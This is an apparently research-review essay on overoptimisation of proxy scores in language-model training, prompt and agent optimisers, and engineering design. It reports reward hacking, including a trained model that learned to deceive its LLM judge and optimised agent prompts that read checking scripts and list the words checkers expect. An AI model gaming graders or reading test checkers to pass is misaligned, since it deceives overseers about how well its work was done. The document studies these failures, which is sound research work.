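Aouad and colleagues conclude that *K* should grow in step with log(*pM*). A smaller *K* wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-*n* selection, *K* is roughly log *n* − 1, so ten times as many comparisons allow about ten times as many draws. The gain grows much more slowly. If *p* were 0.01, the cap on the gain would be 2.5*σ* with 1,000 comparisons and 3.9*σ* with 100,000. They also prove that well-chosen comparisons can bring the gain to within a factor of about √2 of the cap when the data set and *K* are both large.

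To test the theory, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached with up to 8,192 draws. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, a constant plus a multiple of √(log *M*) explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in the highest score. A curve in log *M* fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

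As a rule for when to stop, the result has gaps. The inequality marks the point where more optimisation stops helping, which isn't necessarily where it starts to hurt. The experiments tested the height of the peak, not the recommended distance. Nobody knows *p* for a real product, so a team learns how fast to increase its draws but not how many to start with. The "human" comparisons again came from a gold model. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with real people, and with actual training of the language model, to later work.

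### Penalties on distance

Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the score during reinforcement learning to keep the model near its starting point. The OpenAI researchers found that the penalty did no more than stopping training earlier would. At any given distance from the starting point, the penalised model had a higher proxy score than the unpenalised one but no measurably higher gold score. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same gold-and-proxy design with newer models and also saw no benefit from the penalty.

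Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks that fixed rules can score. The paper's own method instead penalises steep gradients, which steers training away from places where a slight change in the model changes the score a lot. Ackermann and colleagues reason that a slight change would often remove a spuriously high score. For example, an LLM judge may accept a wrong answer because of one particular piece of formatting. Their penalty outperformed a KL penalty in experiments with reward models, rule-based scores and LLM judges. In one run on school mathematics, the gradients steepened just as true accuracy collapsed, and the new penalty prevented the collapse. The method needs no list of failures, but they don't show that it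 helps when the score is wrong over a broad region where gradients are shallow.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some popular methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of responses. These methods might avoid the problem, since they have no separate score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of them (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the ones in the data set.

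The models' win rates again rose and then fell as distance increased. Under the loosest limits on distance, the models did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse, although the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well. A model's accuracy at telling the preferred response from the rejected one poorly predicted the quality of its own summaries, so the usual training statistics would not have revealed the decline.

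Rafailov and colleagues also corrected for a known fault. Models trained in this way tend to write longer answers, because people's choices in the data favour them, so the researchers added a length penalty. This changed the win rate at each distance, but it did not remove the rise and fall and may have made it worse. At small distances the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. Correcting for one known fault was therefore not enough here. The curves don't show what else was wrong, because different faults can lower the average in the same way.

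### Picking the best of many answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can count how often the selected response is correct instead of using a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) did this with a small language model and up to 512 draws. On school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

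They argue that nobody can list every way of exploiting a reward model, so they offer a remedy that doesn't need a list. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical responses. When its prediction is far off, the response is probably unusual, and the method lowers the score. With this correction, accuracy on school mathematics was still 81.1% at 512 draws. On the reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, whereas picking the most typical response and ignoring the reward model kept it at about 22%. This is good evidence that favouring typical responses can prevent much of the damage. It can't help when typical responses share a fault, and the furniture shop's friendly non-answers would be typical after a few hundred rewrites.

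Declines of this kind may be fairly rare with modest numbers of draws. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with up to 32 responses per question. The top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the average response in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. In one of the six, accuracy rose to a peak at two draws and then fell. In three others, selection lowered accuracy from the second draw onwards, eventually by between 7.6 and 17.1 percentage points. One of these three used a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

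Average performance can also rise while performance on some tasks falls. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot chose among up to 75 candidate movements. A checking program predicted the result of each movement, and the researchers deliberately added errors to its predictions. Across all 60 tasks, the robot's rate of safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. On one task, handing over a can of soda, the rate fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75, though the robot made only ten attempts at each setting. On a group of tasks near human hands, the rate fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect clearly.

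### Stopping early in place of studying failures

If quality peaks and then falls, a team can sometimes find the peak and stop there without knowing what causes the fall. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to choose a limit on the number of draws and tested it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about nine percentage points compared with taking 32 draws, and nobody had to explain why the reward models overrated faulty programs. That counts against the strong claim that a person must describe the failures first.

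The method depends on a trustworthy measure of quality for at least a sample of outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers an algorithm that calculates the best stopping point, but it also needs true scores for calibration. The paper relies on a theorem that true quality under best-of-*n* selection changes direction at most once. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that it changes direction no more often than quality does along the proxy's ranking. If Gui and colleagues are right, a team that stops at the first dip may miss a later recovery. They also warn that a sample of 32 responses gives no information about the 33rd draw.

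Even the best stopping point doesn't fix the flaws in the score. For the three reward models that did harm from the second draw, the best stopping point is one draw, which means not using them. The robot's tasks had different peaks, so one limit for all of them would be too high for the soda can or too low for the rest. On a task that involved placing a frying pan, the robot almost never succeeded with the faulty checker, however many candidates it had, but it succeeded every time with an accurate checker and 75 candidates. No stopping rule could have produced that improvement, which would have required someone to find out that the checker was misjudging where objects were.

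The stopping point is also only as reliable as the measure used to find it. Liu and colleagues used a language model with 120 billion parameters as their gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. When they reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose and stayed high, so a team looking for a peak would have had no reason to stop. The trained model had learned to produce responses that deceived the gold judge, even though the researchers had already added a rule against such responses to the judge's instructions. The same responses won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where a different model was the judge. The researchers discovered the deception when they read the responses.

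## Controlled experiments with automatic prompt and agent optimisers

In some prompt optimisers, a language model reads the traces after each trial run, writes down what went wrong and proposes a better prompt. Husain and Shankar's objection that an optimiser can't discover new failures might seem not to apply to these tools.

### How a reflective optimiser works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimiser of this kind. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) starts with a simple prompt and two sets of tasks, one for learning and one for choosing among prompts. It then repeats four steps:

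1. Pick a prompt from a pool, favouring those that do best on at least one of the choosing tasks.
2. Run the system with that prompt on a handful of learning tasks and record the traces.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. Ask it to explain the failures and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same handful of tasks. If the average score rises, add the prompt to the pool and score it on all the choosing tasks. Otherwise discard it.

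When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the choosing tasks. On six benchmarks, with questions kept out of the search, it raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9, and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. But a variant that also merges successful prompts cut Qwen3 8B's score on an instruction-following test from 36.9 to 28.2. Still, these results are good evidence that the method works when the scoring is sound.

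Having the model in step 3 read the traces improves the proposed rewrites, because it can detect any problem visible in a trace, including one the score doesn't measure. But step 4 keeps a rewrite only if it raises the score. At the furniture shop, the model might well put the handover line back, but the tool would discard that rewrite because handovers lose points.

Agrawal and colleagues inverted the score to show how much the result of optimisation depends on it. They used GEPA to search for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics without contradicting the task or omitting anything needed to solve it. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The selected prompt mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and the model ended most of its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number.

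Step 4 also assumes that a gain on the tasks used for selection is evidence of a gain on future tasks, as *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out. The evidence is mixed even on whether a prompt still works well when the model changes. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), which tested scientific reasoning, the advantage of optimised prompts did not reliably transfer between models, and hand-written prompts beat GEPA's on both benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

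### Twelve old tasks and ten new ones

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, studied how optimised agents perform on new tasks. They used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a Linux terminal and that a program marks as passed or failed. They gave each optimiser 200 runs to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks, tested the resulting agents on those 12 plus 10 new hard tasks, and then gave each optimiser another 200 runs on all 22.

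GEPA raised the pass rate on its own 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. On the enlarged set, its agent passed 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the unoptimised agent. The samples are small, with two trials per task, so the results are easier to judge as counts, which can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Original tasks (24 trials) | New tasks (20 trials) | All tasks (44 trials) | All tasks after the second round |
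|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 15 | 10 | 25 | – |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 32 | 34 |

GEPA trails by one trial out of 44 on the enlarged set and by three out of 20 on the new tasks alone. The gap on the new tasks is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

The prompt is better evidence of what went wrong. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and to 195 in the second, and much of the new text consisted of lessons for named tasks. One lesson gave the folder where the checking program for a web-server task looked for a page, and told the agent to read the checking script before doing anything else. A lesson from the second round listed the exact words that another checker looked for in a program's output. Notes like these raise the score only on the tasks they name. Twelve tasks may also be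 too few for GEPA. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) cites a usual range of 20 to 100, and holds back 500 test tasks that share no topics with the ones used in the search.

Meta Harness has an AI agent edit the program around the model instead of the prompt. Its first-round changes were general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished, and the agent it produced did best of all on the new tasks. In the second round, every candidate scored worse than the existing agent. The experiment still continued with one of them, and the total fell from 30 to 26. Keeping the old agent would have avoided this drop.

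RELAI-VCL, which had the highest total at every stage, rejects any edit that improves the targeted tasks by breaking tasks the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues suggest that this no-regression rule also filters out narrow tricks, because an edit that helps one task without hurting any other is more likely to be a real improvement. The experiment can't confirm this interpretation, because no version of RELAI-VCL ran without the rule, and RELAI-VCL could change prompts, tools and code, while GEPA could change only the prompt. Meta Harness had no such rule and passed one more trial on the new tasks than RELAI-VCL.

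RELAI-VCL's edits also include a step to look for the checking program before the agent declares a task finished, and the second round widened the list of places to look. Looking for the checker works across Terminal-Bench, but it may help little when a user's task comes without one. Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark can't expose a shortcut that works on the whole benchmark. It is unclear how much of the gain came from this step.

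All three authors work at RELAI.ai, which makes RELAI-VCL. They have published the optimised agents, so others can repeat the tests.

A no-regression rule is sensible and easy to apply, but it protects only what already has a test. At the furniture shop, it would have allowed the handover line to be removed, since no test covered handovers.

### Six cases in 200 notes

When the failure that matters is rare, even a reasonable score gives a search little useful information. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) had a language model read patients' notes and decide whether each one recorded a given symptom. The search began with a prompt containing only the symptom's name. In each of seven rounds, it ran the prompt on 200 notes and measured sensitivity (the share of real cases found) and specificity (the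 share of other notes correctly ruled out). A model then explained the errors behind whichever measure fell short and rewrote the prompt. Another 200 notes served as a held-out check.

One of the symptoms was brain fog after Covid, which appeared in 3% of notes, or about six in 200. A prompt that always answers "no" would therefore be 97% accurate. In two of the seven rounds, the prompt found none of the held-out cases, yet its accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%. At 95% accuracy, it had missed all six cases and wrongly flagged four other notes.

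Accuracy was not what the search was optimising, however. A plain-language account from the same group, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), describes a system that boosted its scores by becoming more conservative. According to the paper, the search pursued sensitivity and specificity and compared prompts by F1, which is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

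F1 is zero when a prompt finds nothing, a failure that accuracy hides. The search failed because it kept tightening the prompt to reduce false alarms, then loosening it to recover the real cases it had lost, and overcorrected more each time. With six cases, gaining or losing one changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points.

By the seventh round, held-out F1 had fallen from 0.25 to 0.09 for brain fog, from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain (12% of notes) and from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath (23% of notes). Cagan and colleagues conclude that rarer symptoms make the search less stable. The swings in sensitivity fit this conclusion, but F1 fell more for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, than for chest pain.

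They tried two remedies. In the first, a guiding agent told the search to try a different approach whenever a round didn't improve the score. For brain fog, this produced the best F1 on the notes used in the search, 0.47, but an F1 of zero on the held-out notes. With six cases, a prompt scores 0.47 by finding four of them and raising seven false alarms. Each new approach was another chance to find wording that happened to suit those few notes, which is another example of the optimiser's curse. Guidance did serious harm only for brain fog, which had the fewest cases. For chest pain, the guided search scored 0.64 on held-out notes, below the first round's 0.72, and for shortness of breath it matched the first round's 0.75.

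The second remedy was to run all seven rounds and then pick the one with the highest F1 on the search's own notes. A search that swings back and forth may stop on a bad round, so choosing from all the rounds avoided the collapses. But the selector picked the first round for all three symptoms, so stopping after one round would have worked just as well. It also missed the best prompt for brain fog, which came in the second round and scored 0.44 on the held-out notes.

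Cagan and colleagues report that the selected prompt beat an expert word list on brain fog by 331%. The word list had flagged every note, which gave it an F1 of 0.058, so it was easy to beat.

### One bad program among 114

The one-in-200 example has a close counterpart in genomics. In a study drafted in August 2026, Smith (2026, *The Little Scientist*), an independent researcher, tested whether a language model could write programs to find motifs, the short DNA patterns to which certain proteins attach. Smith scored the programs on 15 synthetic data sets during the search for a good program, and later on 53 real ones that the search had not used. On the real data, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

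Smith had the model write 114 programs independently from one set of instructions and 88 from another, then simulated best-of-*n* selection within each pool. In the first pool, the winner's score on real data fell as the number of draws increased. This was because of one program that had the highest synthetic score of the 114 but did badly on real data. The second pool contained no such program, and the winner's real score rose with the number of draws and then levelled off. The experiment shows that one such program can make the selected program worse as draws increase, but two pools are too few to show how often a pool contains one.

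Repeated editing could do more damage. In one run, three successive versions of a program scored 0.816, 0.844 and 0.699 on real data while the synthetic score kept rising. Several long searches ended with programs that scored about 1.0, the maximum, on synthetic data but only 0.58 to 0.60 on real data, or found no motifs in the real data. Versions from the middle of the same searches did well. The program with the best real score in the study, 0.882, had a synthetic score of only 0.836.

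An earlier search by Smith in the same project produced a program that beat STREME, a standard tool, by 0.842 to 0.803 across 132 real data sets, and by the same margin on the 117 sets not used in the search. The search had at first stalled, with no improvement in 49 consecutive runs. Smith investigated and found that the synthetic benchmark then in use tracked real performance too poorly to guide the search, and that a fault was deleting the detailed feedback before the agent could read it. After Smith switched to real data and restored the feedback, the search reached its best result within ten days. This is an example of the weak claim, although Smith made several other changes at the same time, so it is unclear how much the new score contributed.

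The study has one author and one scientific task, and the main experiments used one language model.

### Good onion orders and a worse business

Scoring each decision separately can be misleading when the decisions affect one another, even if each score is sensible. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler in which an AI agent buys stock every morning for 90 days. Their first attempt at training changed the model's parameters rather than its prompt. It covered one skill, restocking onions, and scored each morning's order separately against a fixed buying rule.

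Scores for single decisions went up, but the value of the business after 90 days went down, and the gains did not carry over to other simulated businesses. Bansal and colleagues do not report how much the value fell.

They traced the cause by consulting real wholesalers and following the goods through the simulation. Onions share a truck with other products, and the delivery fee depends on the size of the whole order. Unsold stock ages each day. Every purchase uses cash that also pays for emergency supplies when a customer's order falls short. The onion score left all of this out and rewarded large orders. Some early versions ordered so much that the warehouse turned away up to 306 cases in a quarter.

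So they replaced the score. They restored the business to its saved state from a morning late in the quarter, let the agent run it until the quarter ended, and rewarded the agent if it finished with more profit than an earlier run from the same morning. Delivery fees, spoilage and refused goods all reduce that profit, so the agent could no longer gain by ignoring them.

Turning a measure of the final outcome into a training signal can introduce a new fault. In one variant, the reward was the profit in dollars, and a crashed run counted as a loss of about $65,000. Compared with even one crash, any run that reached the end looked excellent, even if it had earned over $3,000 less than the earlier run. Under this reward, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the simple reward for beating the earlier run.

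The final model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter on a business not used in training, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model under the same instructions. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it may be due to chance. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve.

Of the five experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a search before and after someone studied its failures. But Bansal and colleagues also changed the model's instructions and the range of decisions it trained on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of studying the failures. They work at Oro AI, the company behind the benchmark, and ran the whole experiment in a simulator.

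### A loop judged by 305 people

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* checked a search directly against human judgement. In autoresearch, an AI agent repeatedly changes some code, measures a score, and keeps or discards the change. The agent was Claude Opus 4.7, and the code used DPO to train a small chat model on pairs of responses. The score was the share of held-out pairs in which training had moved the model towards the response GPT-4 marked as better. An untrained model scores 0.500 by definition.

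The loop made 50 attempts over about eight hours, and its final recipe scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training. One attempt had reached 0.508, but the agent couldn't reproduce it. Because the loop accepted changes after a single run, it built its later attempts on what was probably a lucky result.

A researcher then opened a new session with the same model and asked it to review the 50 attempts and propose something the loop had not explored. It suggested training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model (LoRA) and dropping the pairs in which GPT-4 had only slightly preferred one response. This took the researcher about five minutes. Prolific then collected 1,507 comparisons from 305 people, who did not know which model had written which response.

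| Recipe | Score | Comparisons won against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| A: the loop's starting recipe | 0.464 | 52.7% |
| B: the loop's final recipe | 0.492 | 52.1% |
| C: LoRA and filtered pairs | 0.628 | 66.4% |
| D: the same with a larger LoRA | 0.648 | 59.7% |

The score separated the two good recipes from the two poor ones, which makes this a partial counterexample to the worry about proxies. It was less reliable at the top, where D scored highest but C came first in Prolific's ranking from all the comparisons. Prolific attributes this to D having moved too close to GPT-4's bias towards long, structured answers. The data are inconclusive, because people who compared C and D directly chose D 52.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

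Prolific also reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the score and people's preferences. With only four recipes, a random order would do at least that well one time in six. Prolific retrained each recipe for longer before showing its responses to people, so people judged different models from the ones the search had scored.

The loop's main problem was that it searched too narrowly, since the better recipes scored higher as soon as somebody tried them. The agent had named LoRA as promising after its tenth attempt but never tried it. The researcher's prompt contained no account of failures and no expert knowledge, and Prolific suggests that a script could issue the same prompt at intervals. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in showing that autoresearch needs people. It ran the experiment only once and didn't test whether a scripted prompt would have worked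 as well.

### Which outcome each experiment shows

GEPA's first round on Terminal-Bench seems to have improved performance on the measured tasks and worsened it on new ones. However, the loss on new tasks is small enough that the round may have raised the measured score without changing anything else.

In the clinical study, the guided search for brain fog ended worse overall than it began. Its score rose to 0.47, but its final prompt found no held-out cases, while the first round's prompt had found at least one. The evidence is about six patients' notes on each side. The unguided search also ended worse for all three symptoms, but more because of instability than because of a misleading score.

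Smith's run that fell from 0.816 to 0.699 also ended worse overall, but it was better midway through than at the start, so a team that stopped then would have recorded a success.

The onion training is the clearest case of a system that got worse overall while its score improved. The simulator calculates the value of the whole business, so the overall decline is certain.

Prolific's unattended loop fits none of the three outcomes, because its score never reliably exceeded the untrained model's. The step from C to D fits the outcome in which the score rises and nothing else changes. In the step from B to C, the score and people's preferences improved together.

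## Case histories from engineering design

Engineers used computers to optimise wings, columns, controllers and circuits long before anyone optimised a prompt. In several cases the optimised design scored better on the criterion it was optimised for but worked worse in use, and the engineers then changed how they set up the problem.

### A bump for every test condition

In 1987 Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at MIT, designed an aerofoil (the cross-section of a wing) for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes an attempt to improve it by computer. The program minimised drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed. With no other requirements to meet, the program produced an aerofoil too thin to build. After several attempts, Drela settled on five constraints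 covering thickness, edge angles and the wing's tendency to pitch.

Optimising the aerofoil at a lift coefficient of 1.25 cut its calculated drag by 13%. But when Drela calculated the drag at other lift coefficients, he found the gain only very close to 1.25, while the aircraft was expected to fly at anything from 1.0 to 1.5. Giving the program more ways to vary the shape lowered the drag at 1.25 further but narrowed the useful range, so the aerofoils "actually get considerably worse in a practical sense".

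The cause was a small bump that the program had added to the wing. Air near this wing's surface separates and reattaches further back, trapping a pocket of air that adds drag, and the bump filled that pocket. But the pocket moves when the lift changes, so the fixed bump no longer lined up with it. At lower lift, the air separated off the bump and left a larger pocket than before, and at higher lift, the wing stalled sooner.

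Drela next had the program minimise a weighted average of drag at two lift coefficients, which produced an aerofoil with two bumps, and then at six, which produced one with six. The two-bump aerofoil was still worse in practice than the hand-made one. The six-bump aerofoil had a smaller penalty between test conditions, and Drela thought that without the bumps it would be slightly better than the original over part of the range, though hard to build. Each bump helped at one test condition, much as GEPA's notes on named tasks helped only with those tasks.

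Testing at several conditions worked better on a second aerofoil, designed for flight near the speed of sound. Optimising at one speed cut drag by 37% at that speed but raised it at lower speeds. Optimising at four speeds left small bumps, but Drela considered the overall improvement attractive. Drela suggests increasing the number of test conditions in proportion to the number of ways the program can vary the shape, which soon requires a lot of computation.

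Another method is to optimise at one condition and set a limit at others. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* caps drag at a second speed and reports low drag at the design speed, with no increase at lower speeds. *Airfoil Optimization Using Practical Aerodynamic Design Requirements* extends the approach to 18 operating conditions. Even so, twenty years after Drela's paper, Poole, Allen and Rendall (2018), in *Comparison of Point Design and Range-Based Objectives for Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, still described minimising drag at one fixed condition as the most common aerofoil optimisation problem.

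### Columns that buckle in two ways at once

A thin-walled column under too much load can bow as a whole, or its walls can wrinkle. For a square tube made from a fixed amount of material, the load that causes bowing rises with the square of the width. The load that causes wrinkling falls with the fourth power of the width, because a wider tube has thinner walls. Making the tube 10% wider raises the bowing load by 21% and lowers the wrinkling load by 32%. Maximising the smaller of the two loads leads to the width where they are equal.

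That calculation assumes a perfect tube. Real tubes have slight bends and dents, and when bowing and wrinkling set in at the same load, each makes the other worse. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter developed a general theory of these effects in his 1945 doctoral thesis. If a structure loses strength once it buckles, a small imperfection of size *ε* typically reduces its collapse load by a fraction *cε*^(2/3) or *cε*^(1/2), depending on the type of buckling. With *c* = 1, an imperfection of 0.001 reduces the collapse load by 1% under the two-thirds rule and 3.2% under the square-root rule. Both curves are infinitely steep at zero, so even a tiny imperfection weakens the structure disproportionately.

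In the early 1970s Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt, of University College London, warned that optimisation tends to make structures sensitive to small imperfections by bringing the loads that cause different kinds of buckling closer together. A structure may keep carrying its load after one kind of buckling alone, yet collapse suddenly when two kinds happen at once.

Thin cylindrical shells, which have many buckling patterns at nearly the same load, repeatedly collapsed in tests far below their calculated strength before theory explained why. Designers now multiply the calculated load by a "knockdown factor" based on tests, or include imperfections in the calculation. As with the optimiser's curse, the chosen design may still be a good one. If the imperfections are small enough, the strongest real tube has close to the optimal width calculated for a perfect tube, but it is weaker than calculated.

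### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

A controller that holds a submarine at a set depth has to act on noisy sensor readings while waves push the vessel about. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method starts from a mathematical model of the vessel, the waves and the noise. Without trial and error, it calculates the optimal controller for that model, which is the one that minimises the average of a combined measure of squared errors and the effort of correcting them.

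*Editorial* (Safonov and Fan, 1997), the introduction to a journal issue on stability, recounts what happened when engineers applied the method to realistic problems in the 1970s. In one simulation, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results. The cost had left out the stability margin, which is how far the real system can differ from the model before the controller makes it unstable. Older methods for simple controllers included such margins, but the newer theory had dropped them. (Safonov took part in these events, so this is a participant's history.)

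Some early results were reassuring. If a controller can measure the full state of the system exactly, the optimal design stays stable even if its actuators are half as strong as the model assumes, or any amount stronger. In 1978 John Doyle proved that this guarantee disappears when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy readings. The proof is a single small example. In it, the system becomes unstable if the actuators are stronger than the model assumes by more than the fraction

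1/(*df*), where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*).

Here *q* is the weight on errors relative to effort, and *σ* is the assumed strength of the disturbances. The margin is never more than 6.25%. It is 1% when *q* and *σ* are both 60, and 0.04% when they are both 2,300. So raising *q* to get tighter control makes this system more fragile, and the objective function doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if the model were exact. Many LQG controllers have good margins, but optimality doesn't guarantee them, so engineers have to check each design.

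Control theorists responded by developing robust control. The designer states in advance how wrong the model may be, for example that each actuator may be up to 20% stronger or weaker than assumed, and looks for a controller that stays stable across the whole range. The range must include combinations of errors. Safonov and Fan credit Doyle with another example, from 1979, that showed the pitfalls of checking one control loop at a time.

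A specification of this kind lists ways the model may be wrong. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which of these errors would cause a failure, because that can be calculated. But the guarantee doesn't cover errors the designer didn't think to list.

### Circuits that used the laboratory

Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes using an automated search to design a circuit, on a real chip, to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use a block of 100 configurable cells and had no clock. In each generation, a computer loaded 50 candidate circuits onto the chip one after another, played each of them ten half-second tones, and measured the difference in average output voltage between the two frequencies. It then bred the next generation, mostly from the better performers.

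Thompson had already corrected one flaw in this score. Small measurement effects raised the scores of circuits that merely connected the input to the output, and without a correction the search got stuck on them.

After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly under laboratory conditions. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which mattered. Only 32 did, and a few of those had no wired path to the output, so they must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply. Next, Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb and cooled it by opening the windows. The circuit worked throughout the ten-degree range it had been exposed to during the search, but its output was unsteady at 23.5°C and 43°C.

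When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the same population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance, so the dependence on the original part of the chip was fairly easy to correct. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that Thompson later specified an "operational envelope" of conditions that the circuit had to tolerate, including temperature, supply voltage and differences in manufacture. Thompson continued the search on five chips held at the limits of those conditions, and the circuits became reasonably robust in four cases out of five.

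Varying the tests does not always work so well. Gordon and Bentley also describe a search for a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers, in which researchers drew a new sample of test inputs every generation. The search never found a circuit that was correct for all inputs.

At the same university, Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so a score based on frequency alone could not guide the search. Bird and Layzell explain in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well, but when the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope, the signal was weak and unstable. These circuits were using tracks on the circuit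 board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were steady enough to pass for oscillation during each two-millisecond test.

Layzell had introduced this specification gap on purpose, to help the search get started. Some circuits also depended on equipment in the room. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and in earlier experiments some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was attached. Bird and Layzell point out that constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand but would rule out the unconventional designs they hoped to find.

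Simulators let engineers test designs without building them, but they introduce errors of their own. Gordon and Bentley report that circuits evolved in the SPICE simulator often could not be built, because the program allowed currents that no real component could carry. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects dozens of similar cases. In one, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design a controller to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, with a score that penalised large forces. The search quickly found nearly perfect solutions, which made Feldt suspicious. These solutions applied forces so large that the number overflowed in the computer's memory and came out as zero.

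One remedy is to score candidates in more than one way. Gordon and Bentley describe a group with the opposite problem, whose circuits worked in hardware but not in simulation. The group began testing some candidates in each generation on the chip and others in the simulator, which favoured designs that worked in both.

### Buildings that passed a judge and failed a calculation

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on designing concrete buildings. In the paper's own system, a language model proposes changes such as an extra wall, a search program sets the columns' thickness, and a physics engine calculates whether the building meets code limits under gravity, wind and earthquake loads. Once a design meets every limit, the search program looks for the thinnest columns that still meet them.

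To find out how much the physics engine mattered, researchers replaced it with an LLM judge that was given the brief, the limits and the design but no calculated results. They ran 60 design problems three times each. The judge passed 89 of the 180 designs, but the physics engine later confirmed only 37 of those. A stronger judge was wrong about 57% of the designs it accepted, compared with 58% for the first judge. When the physics engine evaluated the designs from the start, 140 passed.

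This is strong evidence that these models could not judge a structure by reading its dimensions, but weaker evidence about overoptimisation. Searching for the thinnest columns the judge would pass may have led the system towards designs the judge overrated. However, the experiment compared ways of checking designs and did not vary the length of the search.

The physics engine also omitted a rule in Chinese building codes that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. When a design failed, the system first tried thicker columns. In its standard layout, a thicker column comes with a deeper beam and leaves a shorter span, which lowers the ratio. With columns 6 metres apart, increasing their thickness from 1.4 to 1.5 metres reduces the ratio from 4.1 to 3.75, which is below the legal minimum.

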